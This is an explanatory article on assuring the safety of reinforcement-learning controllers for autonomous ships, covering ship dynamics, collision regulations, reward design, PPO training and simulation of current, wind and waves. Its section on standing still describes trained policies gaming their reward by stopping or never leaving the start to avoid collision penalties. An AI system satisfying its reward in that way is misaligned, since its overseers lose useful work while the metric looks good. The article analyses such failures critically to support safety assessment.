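# Safety assurance of reinforcement-learning controllers for autonomous surface vessels

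## The vessel, the controller and what has to be shown

An autonomous surface vessel is a ship or boat that steers itself for some or all of a voyage. The term covers everything from a model ship in a laboratory basin to a cargo ship. Other names include "unmanned surface vehicle" and "autonomous ship", and *A review on COLREGs-compliant navigation of autonomous surface vehicles* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2022) treats them as synonyms.

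A conventional autopilot follows a control law that an engineer wrote. Since the mid-2010s researchers have also tried reinforcement learning, in which a program issues commands by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to increase a numerical reward. Training produces a policy, which is a function, usually a neural network, that turns observations into control commands. Because no engineer wrote the policy's behaviour, its safety has to be assessed after training, on a vessel that responds nonlinearly and in water where waves, wind, current and other ships are uncertain.

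### How a ship moves

For steering, engineers usually reduce a ship to motion in the horizontal plane. Surge is movement forwards or backwards, sway is movement sideways, and yaw is turning about the vertical axis. The vector ν = (u, v, r) collects the surge speed u, the sway speed v and the yaw rate r. Rolling, pitching and heaving stay out of the account, and what remains is the three-degree-of-freedom ship model:

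M dν/dt + C(ν)ν + D(ν)ν = τ + w

The matrix M holds the ship's mass and its inertia in turning, together with "added mass", an allowance for the water that the hull has to accelerate along with itself. C(ν)ν collects the Coriolis and centripetal effects, which appear because the axes turn with the ship; through this term, forward speed and turning together produce a sideways force. D(ν)ν is damping, the resistance of the water. On the right, τ is the control force from propellers and rudders, and w is the disturbance, a force that the controller did not command. (Current often enters as a drift added to the ship's velocity instead.) Three more equations turn speeds into a position x north and y east and a heading ψ:

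dx/dt = u cos ψ − v sin ψ, dy/dt = u sin ψ + v cos ψ, dψ/dt = r

The model is nonlinear because C and D depend on ν. A rudder angle that turns the ship the right amount at one speed will turn it too much or too little at another.

The numbers in the matrices differ enormously between vessels. In *COLREG-Compliant Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Surface Vehicle Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, Rasheed and colleagues (2020) trained a policy on the model of CyberShip II, a 1.255 m, 23.8 kg replica of a supply ship at 1:70 scale. Waltz and Okhrin (2022) used a 320 m tanker in *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*. Both teams assumed a calm sea, setting w to zero. Meyer and colleagues argued that, since the equation has the same form for every vessel, success with the small ship gives reason to believe that a learned controller could handle a full-sized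 one. That is a fair reason to try, but it is weaker as evidence of safety, because a policy fits the particular numbers it trained on, and the equation's shared form does not ensure that the policy will work with others.

### Why ships are hard to control

Most vessels under way cannot directly push themselves sideways. A propeller drives the ship along its axis and a rudder turns it, so the ship has two inputs for three motions and is called underactuated. The rudder also produces some sideways force, but only together with a turn. CyberShip II has a bow thruster that could push the bow sideways, but Meyer and colleagues left it out, partly to simplify the policy's task and partly because bow thrusters lose much of their effect at higher speeds.

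An underactuated ship has to turn before it can travel to a point off to one side. It also cannot push sideways against a crosswind, so it has to hold a heading slightly into the wind, with its bow angled away from its direction of travel.

The turn takes a lot of room. *Standards for Ship Manoeuvrability* (2002), from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sets limits for most ships 100 m or longer. The last column below gives these limits for a 320 m tanker.

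| Manoeuvre | Limit in ship lengths | For a 320 m ship |
|---|---|---|
| Distance travelled before the heading has changed by 10°, with 10° of rudder | 2.5 | 800 m |
| Distance along the old course before the heading has changed by 90°, at full rudder | 4.5 | 1,440 m |
| Sideways distance by the time the ship has reversed its heading, at full rudder | 5 | 1,600 m |
| Distance to stop with the engine full astern | 15, or up to 20 for very large ships | 4,800 m, or up to 6,400 m |

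A ship that only just meets these limits counts as satisfactory. Ships have no brakes and stop by running the propeller in reverse. They also keep swinging after the helmsman has reversed the rudder. In the Standards' test with 10° of rudder to alternate sides, a ship that takes 30 seconds or more to travel its own length may swing up to 20° further the first time and 40° the second. If a controller detects a mistake late, the mistake will still affect the ship's motion several hundred metres on. All these limits apply to deep water and calm conditions, so they do not cover the same ship in a gale or a shallow channel.

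### The policy in the control loop

A controller works in a loop. Radar, cameras, satellite positioning and inertial sensors measure the vessel and its surroundings, and a receiver picks up AIS data, the reports of position, course and speed that ships broadcast. Software combines these to estimate the position and motion of own ship (the vessel under control) and each target ship (another vessel it must avoid). A selection of these estimates forms the observation, from which the policy computes a command. The propeller and rudder carry out the command, the ship moves, and the loop repeats. In Waltz and Okhrin's simulation, each cycle takes 3 seconds and the command is a change of rudder angle.

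Meyer and colleagues' policy instead outputs a forward force and a turning moment. To follow the path, it observes the three speeds, the distance from the path and two heading errors. To detect obstacles, simulated rangefinders scan the full circle around the ship, and the observation records how far the ship could travel in each sector and the speed of the nearest moving obstacle there. The team took those obstacle speeds directly from the simulator, where they are exact. A real vessel would have to estimate them from noisy sensors, a problem the team left for later work. Even a faultless record in that simulator would therefore show only how the policy performs with perfect information about traffic.

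### Route, path and avoidance

Route planning finds a route from the vessel's current position to its destination around known obstacles such as islands and shoals. Hu and colleagues consider it mature. Path following keeps the vessel close to a path fixed in advance, without a timetable, whereas trajectory tracking also requires the vessel to be at given points at given times. Collision avoidance changes the path locally when another ship or an obstacle is in the way, then returns the vessel to its original path.

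Traditional systems give each task its own module. Learned controllers often combine path following and collision avoidance in one network that maps observations to rudder commands. This avoids some awkward interfaces between modules, but the system no longer produces a re-planned path that somebody could check before the ship begins to turn.

The usual measure of path following is the cross-track error, the vessel's sideways distance from the path. If p is the vessel's position and p_d(ω) the point on the path at distance ω along it, then

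ε = ‖p − p_d(ω*)‖, where ω* is the value of ω that makes the distance smallest.

For a straight path due north, a vessel 30 m east of the line has a cross-track error of 30 m wherever it is along the line. On a winding path, the nearest point can jump from one bend to another. Meyer and colleagues avoid this by starting each search from the previous nearest point and finding the closest point in that neighbourhood. Their ε is a distance that does not distinguish left from right, so the observation also includes the heading change that would aim the vessel at a point further along the path.

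A low cross-track error alone does not show that a controller is safe. Avoiding an approaching ship often requires leaving the path, so a policy that never leaves it can have a low cross-track error and still cause a collision.

### The collision regulations

The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) govern how ships behave when they meet. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reprints the text in *U.S. Coast Pilot 4, Navigation Rules* (2022). The rules cover three kinds of encounter between power-driven vessels in sight of one another. In a head-on meeting, both ships turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side. In a crossing, the ship that has the other on its starboard side is the give-way vessel, which must keep clear and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead of the other. A ship that overtakes another must keep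 out of its way. When one ship must give way, the other is the stand-on vessel and must at first hold its course and speed.

Implementing this in software requires specific angles. Waltz and Okhrin use those in the following table, measured clockwise from own ship's heading unless stated otherwise.

| Encounter | Where the target ship lies | Target's heading relative to own ship's | Own ship's duty |
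|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | within 5° of dead ahead | 175° to 185° | turn to starboard |
| Crossing from starboard | 5° to 112.5° | 185° to 292.5° | give way |
| Crossing from port | 247.5° to 355° | 67.5° to 175° | stand on |
| Overtaking | own ship is 112.5° to 247.5° from the target's bow, and faster along the target's course | within 67.5° | keep clear, on either side |

The 112.5° comes from the regulations, which define overtaking as coming up from more than 22.5° behind the other ship's beam. The 5° does not come from the regulations, which describe a head-on ship only as "ahead or nearly ahead" and require a ship in doubt to assume a head-on situation. This software therefore treats a target at 6° as a crossing ship, while a human officer may well treat it as head-on, and any count of rule violations will depend on the angle the programmer chose.

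Much of the rest of the regulations is even vaguer. The give-way vessel must take "early and substantial action". Under Rule 8, a change of course should be large enough for the other ship to notice, and a succession of small alterations should be avoided. A controller that issues a new command every few seconds may produce exactly that. Waltz and Okhrin point out that the rules lack measurable quantities for judging compliance. The regulations were written for seafarers, and Rule 2 even allows vessels to depart from them when necessary to avoid immediate danger.

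The stand-on vessel must at first hold its course and speed. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, and must do so once the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. In fog, these roles no longer apply. Under Rule 19, any ship that detects another by radar alone and finds a risk of collision must take avoiding action itself.

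These stand-on duties are easy to leave out of an experiment. Waltz and Okhrin let target ships sail straight on, so they concentrate on cases in which own ship gives way. Meyer and colleagues make own ship always give way, arguing that it is much smaller than the ships it meets and that Rule 18 protects vessels restricted in their ability to manoeuvre. That reading seems generous, because the regulations reserve the phrase for ships hampered by the nature of their work, such as dredgers and cable layers, and a large ship does not qualify by size alone.

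### A worked encounter

Whether two ships are in danger of colliding depends on the closest point of approach, the place where they will be nearest if both hold course and speed. Let p be the target ship's position minus own ship's, and q the target ship's velocity minus own ship's. The time to the closest approach and the distance at that moment are

t = −(p · q) / (q · q) and d = ‖p + t q‖.

Suppose own ship heads north at 5 m/s (a little under 10 knots), while a target ship 1,000 m to the east and 1,200 m to the north heads west, also at 5 m/s. In east and north components, p = (1,000, 1,200) and q = (−5, −5), so t = 11,000 / 50 = 220 s. By then own ship has moved 1,100 m north, and the target ship is 100 m west and 100 m north of own ship. The distance between them is √(100² + 100²), or about 141 m.

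The target ship lies about 40° off own ship's starboard bow on a westerly heading, so this is a crossing from starboard and own ship must give way. The natural manoeuvre is an early and obvious turn to starboard to pass behind the target ship. An officer on the bridge would also see a warning in the target's bearing, which shifts by only about 4° in the first 100 seconds. Under Rule 7, a risk of collision exists if the compass bearing does not appreciably change.

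A distance of 141 m is ample for two 5 m boats, but two 320 m tankers would have collided, because the distance is measured from midship to midship and their hulls would already overlap. The tankers would also have little room to turn. They start 1,562 m apart, and a ship of their length that only just meets the manoeuvring standards may travel 1,440 m along its original course before it has turned 90 degrees.

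The calculation can also understate the risk between two ships side by side on nearly the same course. Their closest approach may be far in the future or already past, but one small turn can make it imminent. Waltz and Okhrin therefore also use the present distance, and draw a safety zone around own ship that reaches one to three ship lengths. They count a collision when the middle of a target ship enters this zone. If another team counts only contact between hulls, the two collision rates are not comparable.

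### The claim and its evidence

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, adopted in May 2026, defines verification and validation separately. Verification is testing and evaluation to prove that a system meets its technical requirements at a particular stage of development. Validation is testing and evaluation to prove that the system is effective, dependable and safe in real-world operation, in both normal and adverse conditions. For example, a policy could pass verification by keeping its cross-track error under 20 m in a simulator, but fail validation because the simulator did not model currents.

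Hafver (2025), in *Et rammeverk for trygg bruk og kvalitetssikring av KI*, follows the standard ISO 15026-1 in defining assurance as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". These grounds include test results and the argument that connects them to the claim. *AssuranceOps*, from DNV, a company that assesses ships and other technical systems, gives the example "The ship can navigate safely in fog". That claim depends on two narrower ones, that the vision model copes with reduced visibility and that the navigation system remains robust in those conditions, and each needs its own evidence. Certification is the formal final step, in which an authority, or an organisation it recognises, issues a certificate after a survey has confirmed that the ship complies with the requirements.

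For a learned ship controller the claim has this form: within a stated operating envelope, the rate of collisions and rule violations stays below a stated bound. The operating envelope is the set of waters, traffic, weather and vessel conditions for which the claim is made. With E for the envelope, b for the bound and a scenario meaning one run's starting conditions, path, obstacles, traffic and weather,

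Pr(collision or rule violation in a scenario from E) ≤ b.

Someone must still decide what counts as a violation, how often each kind of scenario occurs in E, whether the rate is per encounter or per hour at sea, and how much statistical confidence the evidence must give. The ship also needs something safe to do, which the Code calls a fallback state, when the weather or a fault takes it outside the envelope.

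A success rate alone is not enough to show that a controller is safe. For example, *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.0% success in simulations with ten target ships, more traffic than in the controller's training. This may be a respectable research result on a hard problem, but a safety claim based on it would still need to explain the failures in nearly one run in five, and would hold only for traffic like that in the simulation.

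Accident statistics do not supply the bound either. Waltz and Okhrin cite a European figure that human actions caused over 53% of maritime accidents between 2014 and 2020, but this is a share of accidents, not a rate per encounter that a machine could match or beat. The goal of the MASS Code is the level of safety expected of a conventional ship, but someone still has to express that level as a number.

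Inspecting the policy alone cannot show that the controller is safe. A simple autopilot has perhaps three adjustable gains, and an engineer can work out what each does. A small neural network with 30 inputs, two layers of 64 units and two outputs has 6,274 parameters, and none of them stands for "give way to a ship on the starboard side". The network's behaviour in that situation depends on thousands of parameters acting together. Software can sometimes prove limits on a network's output over a range of inputs. This is useful, but limits on the rudder command do not establish where the ship will go. Whether a given command leads to a collision depends on M, C and D, the wind, errors in the observation and what the other ship does next, none of which is in the network's parameters.

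## How a controller is trained and what faults training leaves

Training a ship controller requires a simulated vessel, varied scenarios and a reward formula. In each scenario, the policy issues commands, the simulator computes how the ship moves, and the formula scores the result. An algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring commands more likely. No one shows the policy a correct manoeuvre. If it learns to turn to starboard for an oncoming ship, it does so because such turns scored well in the simulator.

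### One training run

In *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance*, Meyer, Robinson and colleagues (2019) trained a controller on scenarios with a calm sea and stationary obstacles. Each scenario has a start and a goal 400 m apart, a smooth path through a few random waypoints, and 20 round obstacles with a mean radius of 30 m scattered around the path.

The observation consists of 32 numbers. Six describe the vessel's motion and its position relative to the path: three speeds, the cross-track error and two course errors. One represents the weight the reward gives to path following. The other 25 summarise the obstacles detected by 225 simulated rangefinders, which cover an arc of 240° with a range of 150 m. Every nine neighbouring beams form a sector.

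The team reduces the nine distances to one number by calculating how far a vessel 4 m wide could travel in the sector before every gap becomes too narrow, a method they call feasibility pooling. Using the shortest distance would make a passable gap look closed, and using the longest would hide a small rock close to the bow.

Every 0.14 seconds, the policy uses these 32 numbers to compute a propeller thrust and a rudder command. During training, the program adds random variation to the commands so that the policy can learn from actions it would not otherwise take. An episode ends when the vessel reaches the goal, hits something or accumulates a reward below −5,000, and a new random scenario follows. The team ran 1,157 episodes, which amounted to more than 4 million steps and about six and a half days of simulated sailing. Training took 48 hours on a laptop processor.

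### The policy update

The algorithm in this study is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It tries to raise the return, the sum of all later rewards, in which each further step into the future counts a little less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ = 0.999.

At this value, a reward 1,000 steps (140 seconds) ahead counts for 37% of an immediate one. A second network learns to estimate V(s), the expected return from situation s. When a command takes the vessel from s to s′ and earns reward r, the difference r + γV(s′) − V(s) shows whether the result was better or worse than expected. PPO combines these differences over many steps into the command's advantage A.

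The update then makes commands with a positive advantage more likely and commands with a negative advantage less likely. Let ρ be the probability of a command under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − c, 1 + c) A), with c = 0.2,

where "clip" replaces any ρ outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer end of that range. Suppose a turn to starboard has A = 5. Raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 lifts the objective from 5 to 6, but a further rise adds nothing, so the update has no reason to go beyond it. If A = −5, lowering ρ below 0.8 likewise brings no further gain. The minimum matters when an update goes the wrong way: making that bad command 1.5 times as likely counts in full, at −7.5.

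Clipping limits how much a single lucky or unlucky batch of episodes can change the policy. This makes training steadier but does not make the ship safer, because PPO will still gradually learn a dangerous manoeuvre if the reward favours it.

### What the weight lambda decides

Path following and collision avoidance pull against each other, and the reward has to put a price on both. In simplified notation, Meyer and colleagues used

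r = λ r_path + (1 − λ) r_avoid − 1.2λ, or r = −2,000 (1 − λ) on a collision,

r_path = (U/U_max · cos χ + 1)(e^(−0.05|ε|) + 1) − 1.

Here U is the speed, U_max its maximum of 2 m/s, χ the course error and ε the cross-track error in metres. r_avoid is the negative of a weighted average of 1/(0.005x²) over all rangefinders, with those pointing ahead weighted most, where x is the measured distance. The penalty of 1.2λ per step is meant to stop the vessel from scoring well by waiting in a safe place.

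Suppose a small rock lies on the path. The vessel can pass it at full speed, parallel to the path, at a distance of 10 m or 40 m, which is also the cross-track error. For simplicity, this example counts only one rangefinder, pointing at the rock, and omits the penalty per step, which is the same for both manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | r_path | r_avoid | Score per step at λ = 0.5 | Score per step at λ = 0.9 |
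|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pass, 10 m | 2.21 | −2.00 | 0.11 | 1.79 |
| Wide pass, 40 m | 1.27 | −0.13 | 0.57 | 1.13 |

The wide pass wins at λ = 0.5 and the close pass at λ = 0.9. The preference changes at about 0.67.

The weights also imply an acceptable risk of collision that nobody explicitly set. Over 20 seconds, or 143 steps, the close pass at λ = 0.9 scores about 94 points more than the wide one, while a collision subtracts 200. If the goal lies just beyond the rock, so that a collision forfeits little later reward, the close pass has the higher expected score even with a 30% chance of hitting the rock. A collision earlier on the path would lower the score more, because it would also forfeit the rewards for the rest of the trip.

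To measure the effect of λ directly, the team drew a new λ for each training episode and included it in the observation, so that one policy could follow different strategies. They then tested the policy in 100 random scenarios at each of nine λ settings, seven of which appear below.

| λ | Runs that reached the goal | Mean cross-track error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 22.1 m |
| 0.9 | 84% | 22.2 m |
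| 0.5 | 88% | 23.2 m |
| 0.1 | 95% | 27.0 m |
| 0.01 | 98% | 33.7 m |
| 0.001 | 99% | 41.4 m |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 80.8 m |

The differences among the first three rows are small enough to be chance, but the trend further down is clear. A failure here is any run that did not reach the goal, whether or not the vessel collided with anything. The vessel got a perfect score at the lowest setting, but it tended to go round the whole cluster of obstacles and was on average 81 m off a path whose ends are only 400 m apart. That works in open water, but it would put the vessel aground in a channel 100 m wide.

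The first row is also odd because the vessel still reached the goal in 87 runs, even though the collision penalty is zero at λ = 1. A collision still ends the episode and all further reward, and the same network had also trained at lower settings, which probably helped. For assurance, each setting is in effect a different controller, so a test at one value of λ is poor evidence about another.

### Traffic and collision rules in the reward

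In their 2020 study Meyer and colleagues added moving ships and made λ depend on the encounter. For a ship at distance x metres,

λ = 1 / (1 + e^(a − bx)),

with a = 4 and b = 0.003 if the ship is approaching, and a = 2 and b = 0.005 if it is moving away. An approaching ship gives λ = 0.62 at 1,500 m but only 0.08 at 500 m, so path following almost drops out of the reward as the ship comes near. Once the ship is moving away, λ at 500 m is back at 0.62.

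This reward reflects the collision regulations only through penalties of different strength for ships to starboard, to port and astern. The team chose the complete formula's 20 parameters by intuition and adjusted them after watching the results. The vessel reliably turned to starboard in head-on meetings, but it crossed ahead of target ships that approached from more than 45° to one side. The team found this sensible because the margin was good and no sharp turn was necessary. But Rule 15 discourages a give-way vessel from crossing ahead, so an assessor might well count the manoeuvre as a violation.

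Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these penalties for other ships with a collision risk index:

CRI = max(0, 0.3 √(u_d u_t) + 0.2 u_θ + 0.3 u_R + 0.2 u_v).

The term u_d depends on how near the closest point of approach is, and u_t on how soon it will occur. u_d is 1 below 320 m and falls to 0 at 1,500 m. Because the formula multiplies the two terms, a close pass in the distant future adds little to the index. The term u_θ depends on the target ship's bearing and is larger to starboard, u_R depends on the present distance, and u_v is the share of the target's speed that points towards own ship. Each target ship in range lowers the reward by ten times its index.

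The team first weighted the risk index with values from the literature, which stress the closest point of approach, but the policy did not behave as they wanted. They shifted weight to bearing, distance and approach speed, and added u_v specifically to discourage crossing ahead. The final index therefore reflects the adjustments needed to get the desired behavior from this policy as well as the risk itself. Grading the policy with the same index would reveal little, so an assessment needs its own criteria.

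The resulting policy behaved correctly in all 100 runs of each of three tests: a head-on meeting, a crossing from starboard and a crossing from port. Each test had one target ship, with angles within 5° of a standard encounter. The study covers Rules 14 to 16 but leaves out Rule 8, which requires large and obvious alterations, as too hard to quantify.

Reward design remains a matter of judgement in recent work. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous and Sustainable Marine Vessel Navigation*, also use PPO, with a basic reward of 1.5g − f − s. Here g is the progress towards the destination in nautical miles, f a charge for fuel and s a charge for collision risk. Arrival earns 30 extra points, and there are deductions for lateness and for moving away from the destination. The risk charge is an average over the target ships:

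s = average of (1 − d/d_safe)(1 − |t|/15 min),

where d and t are the distance and time to the closest approach, and each bracket stays between 0 and 1.

Because the 2026 formula averages risk across ships, harmless ships reduce the penalty for a dangerous one. If one ship out of ten is about to collide with own ship and the other nine pose no threat, s is 0.1, and the reward for moving about 120 m closer to the destination offsets it. Larsen, Heiberg and colleagues add up the risks instead, which avoids this problem. The 2026 formula also has no separate penalty for a collision, and because it ignores the sign of t, a ship that passed a minute ago counts the same as one that will pass in a minute. These faults do not prove that the trained policy is unsafe, but they are a reason to test it with one dangerous ship among many harmless ones.

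### Standing still, and islands that vanish

A policy can also satisfy its reward with useless behaviour. Larsen, Teigen and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms' Ability to Safely Navigate Challenging Waters*, trained PPO and three other algorithms (DDPG, TD3 and SAC) on paths 8 km long. The reward penalised both collisions and closeness to obstacles. PPO coped with every training environment. The other three averaged less than half of the path once fixed obstacles were added, but their collision records stayed nearly perfect, so anyone counting only collisions would have rated them highly. In the simplest environment with obstacles, the DDPG and SAC vessels stopped when they met an obstacle, and the TD3 vessel never left the start.

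The team then simplified the reward. They removed the penalty for closeness, cut the collision penalty from 10,000 to 1,000, and scored all other steps between −1 and 0, where 0 means full speed exactly on the path. In the hardest training environment, average progress rose from almost nothing to 84% for DDPG and 90% for TD3. But performance dropped sharply in a test scenario with real islands from the Trondheim Fjord, and none of the four vessels found a way through in the study's sample run.

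The team attributes this to the sensors. The 180 rangefinder beams form nine sectors, and feasibility pooling reports an obstacle only when the obstacle leaves no gap wide enough for the vessel. If the sectors were equally wide, each would span 40°. An obstacle 600 m across, typical of the training environment, fills such a sector from roughly 800 m away. An islet 40 m across, like some of those in the fjord, fills it only from about 55 m. If the islet straddles the boundary between two sectors, it can disappear from the observation again, and because the network has no memory, it then acts as if the islet were never there.

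The original reward had hidden this weakness because its closeness penalty trained the policy to keep well away from everything, which left some room when an islet suddenly appeared. The new reward removed that margin. It also penalized an immediate collision only a little more than standing still. With PPO's discount factor, a vessel that stood still until the run was cut off would lose about 865 points, while one that collided immediately would lose 1,000. This may have contributed to PPO's collision record among the islands, which was the worst of the four, though the team does not make this argument.

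So a controller can depend on a detail of the simulator that nobody treated as a safety assumption, in this case the size of the obstacles. The calm sea is another such detail, and Larsen and colleagues doubt that their controllers would transfer well to the physical model ship. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator during training, helps only with the properties that somebody thought to vary. A controller with richer sensors can still depend on such details, including the resolution of its input. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues represent traffic as an image of 64 by 64 cells. If the image covers 10 by 10 nautical miles, as in their example, each cell is about 290 m wide, so two small vessels can occupy the same cell.

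### Rare encounters and random seeds

A vessel steered by the 2020 controller of Meyer and colleagues got lost in an archipelago after meeting a ship in a narrow passage. The team says this was probably because the training obstacles were circles in open water, which the vessel could always go around, and the passage left no way around. Larsen, Teigen and colleagues later wrote that this controller had a 100% success rate in its fjord scenarios, but the 2020 paper gives no such rate. It shows sample tracks, including one of the lost vessel.

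Even an encounter that the scenario generator can produce may rarely or never appear in training. If a certain kind occurs in one episode out of 1,000, there is a 31% chance that it never comes up in a run of 1,157 episodes, as in the 2019 study. If it comes up once, it has little influence, because PPO discards its data after each update. For each update, the 2019 study collected 1,024 steps from each of eight parallel simulations. An average episode lasted about 3,500 steps, so one such episode would have affected about four of nearly 500 updates and supplied at most an eighth of the data for each. The average reward would barely change if the policy handled that encounter badly. Once someone has found a failure, adding it to the training scenarios can help.

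The result of training also depends on chance. Random numbers, generated from a starting number called the seed, set the network's initial parameters, the scenarios and the variations in the commands. Two runs with identical code but different seeds can produce policies that have similar average scores but behave differently in a particular crossing. Larsen, Teigen and colleagues trained only one policy per algorithm in each environment, so their comparison cannot separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the seed.

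To show that a training method is reliable, a team has to repeat it with several random seeds and report the worst result as well as the average. But evidence that a vessel is safe has to come from tests of the exact network installed on board. If the developer retrains that network, even with the same code and reward, the earlier test results don't apply to the new one.

### A limit instead of a penalty

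With a penalty, the designer sets the price of a collision and finds out afterwards how many collisions the policy has at that price. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from the other end. The designer defines a cost, such as 1 for a run with a collision and 0 for any other run, and sets a limit d on its average. With R for the return and C for the total cost of a run, the task becomes:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d,

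where E stands for the average over all runs. A common method maximises E[R] − μ(E[C] − d) and adjusts μ along the way. While the average cost is above d, the algorithm raises μ, and when the cost falls below d, it lowers μ again. The price of a collision is then a result of training, and the designer no longer has to guess it. The 2019 results allow a crude version by hand: somebody willing to accept 2% failures could go down the table to λ = 0.01 and accept a cross-track error of 33.7 m.

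This is an improvement, because people can discuss an acceptable failure rate more sensibly than a penalty of 2,000 points. But the limit applies to an average. With d = 0.01, a policy may collide in one run out of 100. It would still meet the constraint if 98% of scenarios were free of collisions and the other 2%, perhaps all crossings in narrow water, ended in a collision half the time.

A limit on average cost constrains single runs even less when the cost can vary in size. Let C be the number of seconds that another ship spends inside own ship's safety zone, with an average limit of d = 2 seconds. Then 99 runs with no intrusion and one with 200 seconds of intrusion meet the limit exactly. For a single run, the limit guarantees only Markov's inequality, Pr(C ≥ k) ≤ d/k, which here allows 200 seconds or more of intrusion in up to 1% of runs.

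A limit of zero on the average cost would in theory exclude violations, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is practically always zero. Training only estimates the average from a finite number of simulated runs, so it cannot confirm that it is zero, and the result covers only the scenarios and the ship model in the simulator. Some algorithms also discount the cost as they do the reward. At γ = 0.999, a collision 3,000 steps into a run counts as 0.05 of a collision, so a policy could meet a limit of 0.05 while colliding once in every run, at step 3,000 or later.

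Preventing a violation in a particular run requires checking each command as the policy issues it. Larsen, Teigen and colleagues suggest doing this with a predictive safety filter, which corrects unsafe commands while the vessel is under way.

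## Simulating the ship, waves, current and wind

The training results so far come from simulators, most of them with a calm sea. A simulated run is evidence about a real ship only if the same commands, in the same conditions, would move the real ship in nearly the same way. The accuracy needed depends on the claim. A position error of 20 m hardly matters if the controller passes other ships at 300 m in the simulator, but if it passes them at 30 m, the real ship could collide where the simulated one did not.

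The simulator therefore has to reproduce the hull, the propeller and rudder forces with their delays, the sensor errors, and the current, wind and waves at the strengths found in the operating envelope.

### Current and the crab angle

A current carries the ship along with the water, so the usual model treats it as a velocity, ν_c. The hull forces in the ship equation then depend on the ship's velocity relative to the water, ν_r = ν − ν_c. The current exerts no force on a ship that drifts freely at the current's velocity.

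*Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (Vaaler, Husa and colleagues, 2023) varies the speed and direction of the current as a bounded random walk. Each new value is the previous one plus a small random step, and both the step and the value are limited. *Sim2Sea* (Cui, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a main direction and a peak speed for each training episode. The main flow varies between 80% and 100% of the peak, plus a small random component. The paper argues that currents near the shore mostly keep their direction over short periods. Neither model has a sharp boundary between still and moving water, which a ship may meet at a harbour mouth.

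Suppose a ship heads north at 5 m/s through the water while a current of 1 m/s runs east. If the ship simply steers north, it leaves its path at 60 m a minute. To stay on the path it has to point into the current by a crab angle β, so that its own sideways motion cancels the drift:

U sin β = V_c, or β = arcsin(V_c / U),

where U is the speed through the water and V_c the speed of the cross-current. Here V_c/U is 0.2 and β is about 11.5°. The following table keeps the current at 1 m/s and slows the ship down.

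| Speed through the water | Current as share of that speed | Crab angle | Speed along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10% | 5.7° | 9.95 m/s |
| 5 m/s | 20% | 11.5° | 4.90 m/s |
| 2 m/s | 50% | 30.0° | 1.73 m/s |
| 1.25 m/s | 80% | 53.1° | 0.75 m/s |
| 1 m/s | 100% | 90° | 0 |
| 0.8 m/s | 125% | none | leaves the path |

In the last row, the equation has no solution because a sine cannot exceed 1. Even if the ship points straight into the current, it drifts off at 0.2 m/s. No controller can prevent this, so a failure in such a scenario is not evidence about the policy. Those conditions belong outside the operating envelope, and the ship needs a fallback before it reaches them. The ship can also enter them by slowing down, which is an ordinary way to avoid a collision.

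Vaaler and colleagues cap the current at about 20% of their model ship's top speed, expressly to keep the ship controllable. At that limit, the ship needs a crab angle of up to 11.5° at full speed and almost 24° at half speed.

Current can also change which collision rule applies, an effect that tests in calm water never produce. If two equally fast ships approach each other along the same line in the 20% current, both point 11.5° into it. Each then has the other 11.5° off its bow, one to starboard and one to port. By the angles that Waltz and Okhrin use, this is a crossing rather than a head-on meeting, so one ship must give way and the other must stand on.

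### Wind and waves

Wind pushes on the part of the ship above the water. The load depends on the apparent wind, which is the wind as felt on the moving ship. With V for its speed and γ for its angle from the bow, Sheltraw, Lazouski and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID*, use

force along the ship = −½ρV² C_X A_F cos γ,

force across the ship = ½ρV² C_Y A_L sin γ,

turning moment = ½ρV² C_N A_L L sin 2γ.

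Here ρ is the density of air, A_F and A_L are the areas of the ship exposed to wind from the front and from the side, L is the ship's length, and the three C's are coefficients for its shape. Because the wind speed is squared, doubling it quadruples the load. The moment is largest when the wind comes from 45° off the bow or stern.

A 5 m/s wind exerts a force of 1.6 N on the team's 1.05 m boat from ahead and 0.5 N from the side, and a moment of up to 0.8 N m. Each of the two propellers can push with up to 20 N, so this is a mild disturbance. The team used nominal coefficients and did not fit them to measurements. The small sideways force looks doubtful, since the boat's side is larger than its front.

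For waves, engineers use a spectrum S(ω), which describes how the energy of the sea is distributed over wave frequencies ω. To make a sea surface, a simulator adds many sine waves with random phases, each with the amplitude √(2S(ω)Δω), where Δω is the width of its frequency band. A common choice is JONSWAP, named after a measurement project in the North Sea:

S(ω) = α g² ω⁻⁵ exp(−1.25 (ω_p/ω)⁴) · 3.3^b.

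The wind speed and the fetch, the distance over which the wind has blown, determine the peak frequency ω_p and the energy level α. The last factor sharpens the peak because the exponent b is 1 at the peak and falls towards 0 on both sides.

Sheltraw and colleagues use this spectrum with a correction for water depth. Their training waves are simulated for a wind speed of 4 m/s, a fetch of 100 km and a depth of 50 m. The standard JONSWAP relation ω_p = 22 (g² / (wind speed × fetch))^(1/3) then gives a peak period of about 4.6 seconds. A depth of 50 m barely affects waves that short, so the correction had almost no effect in training.

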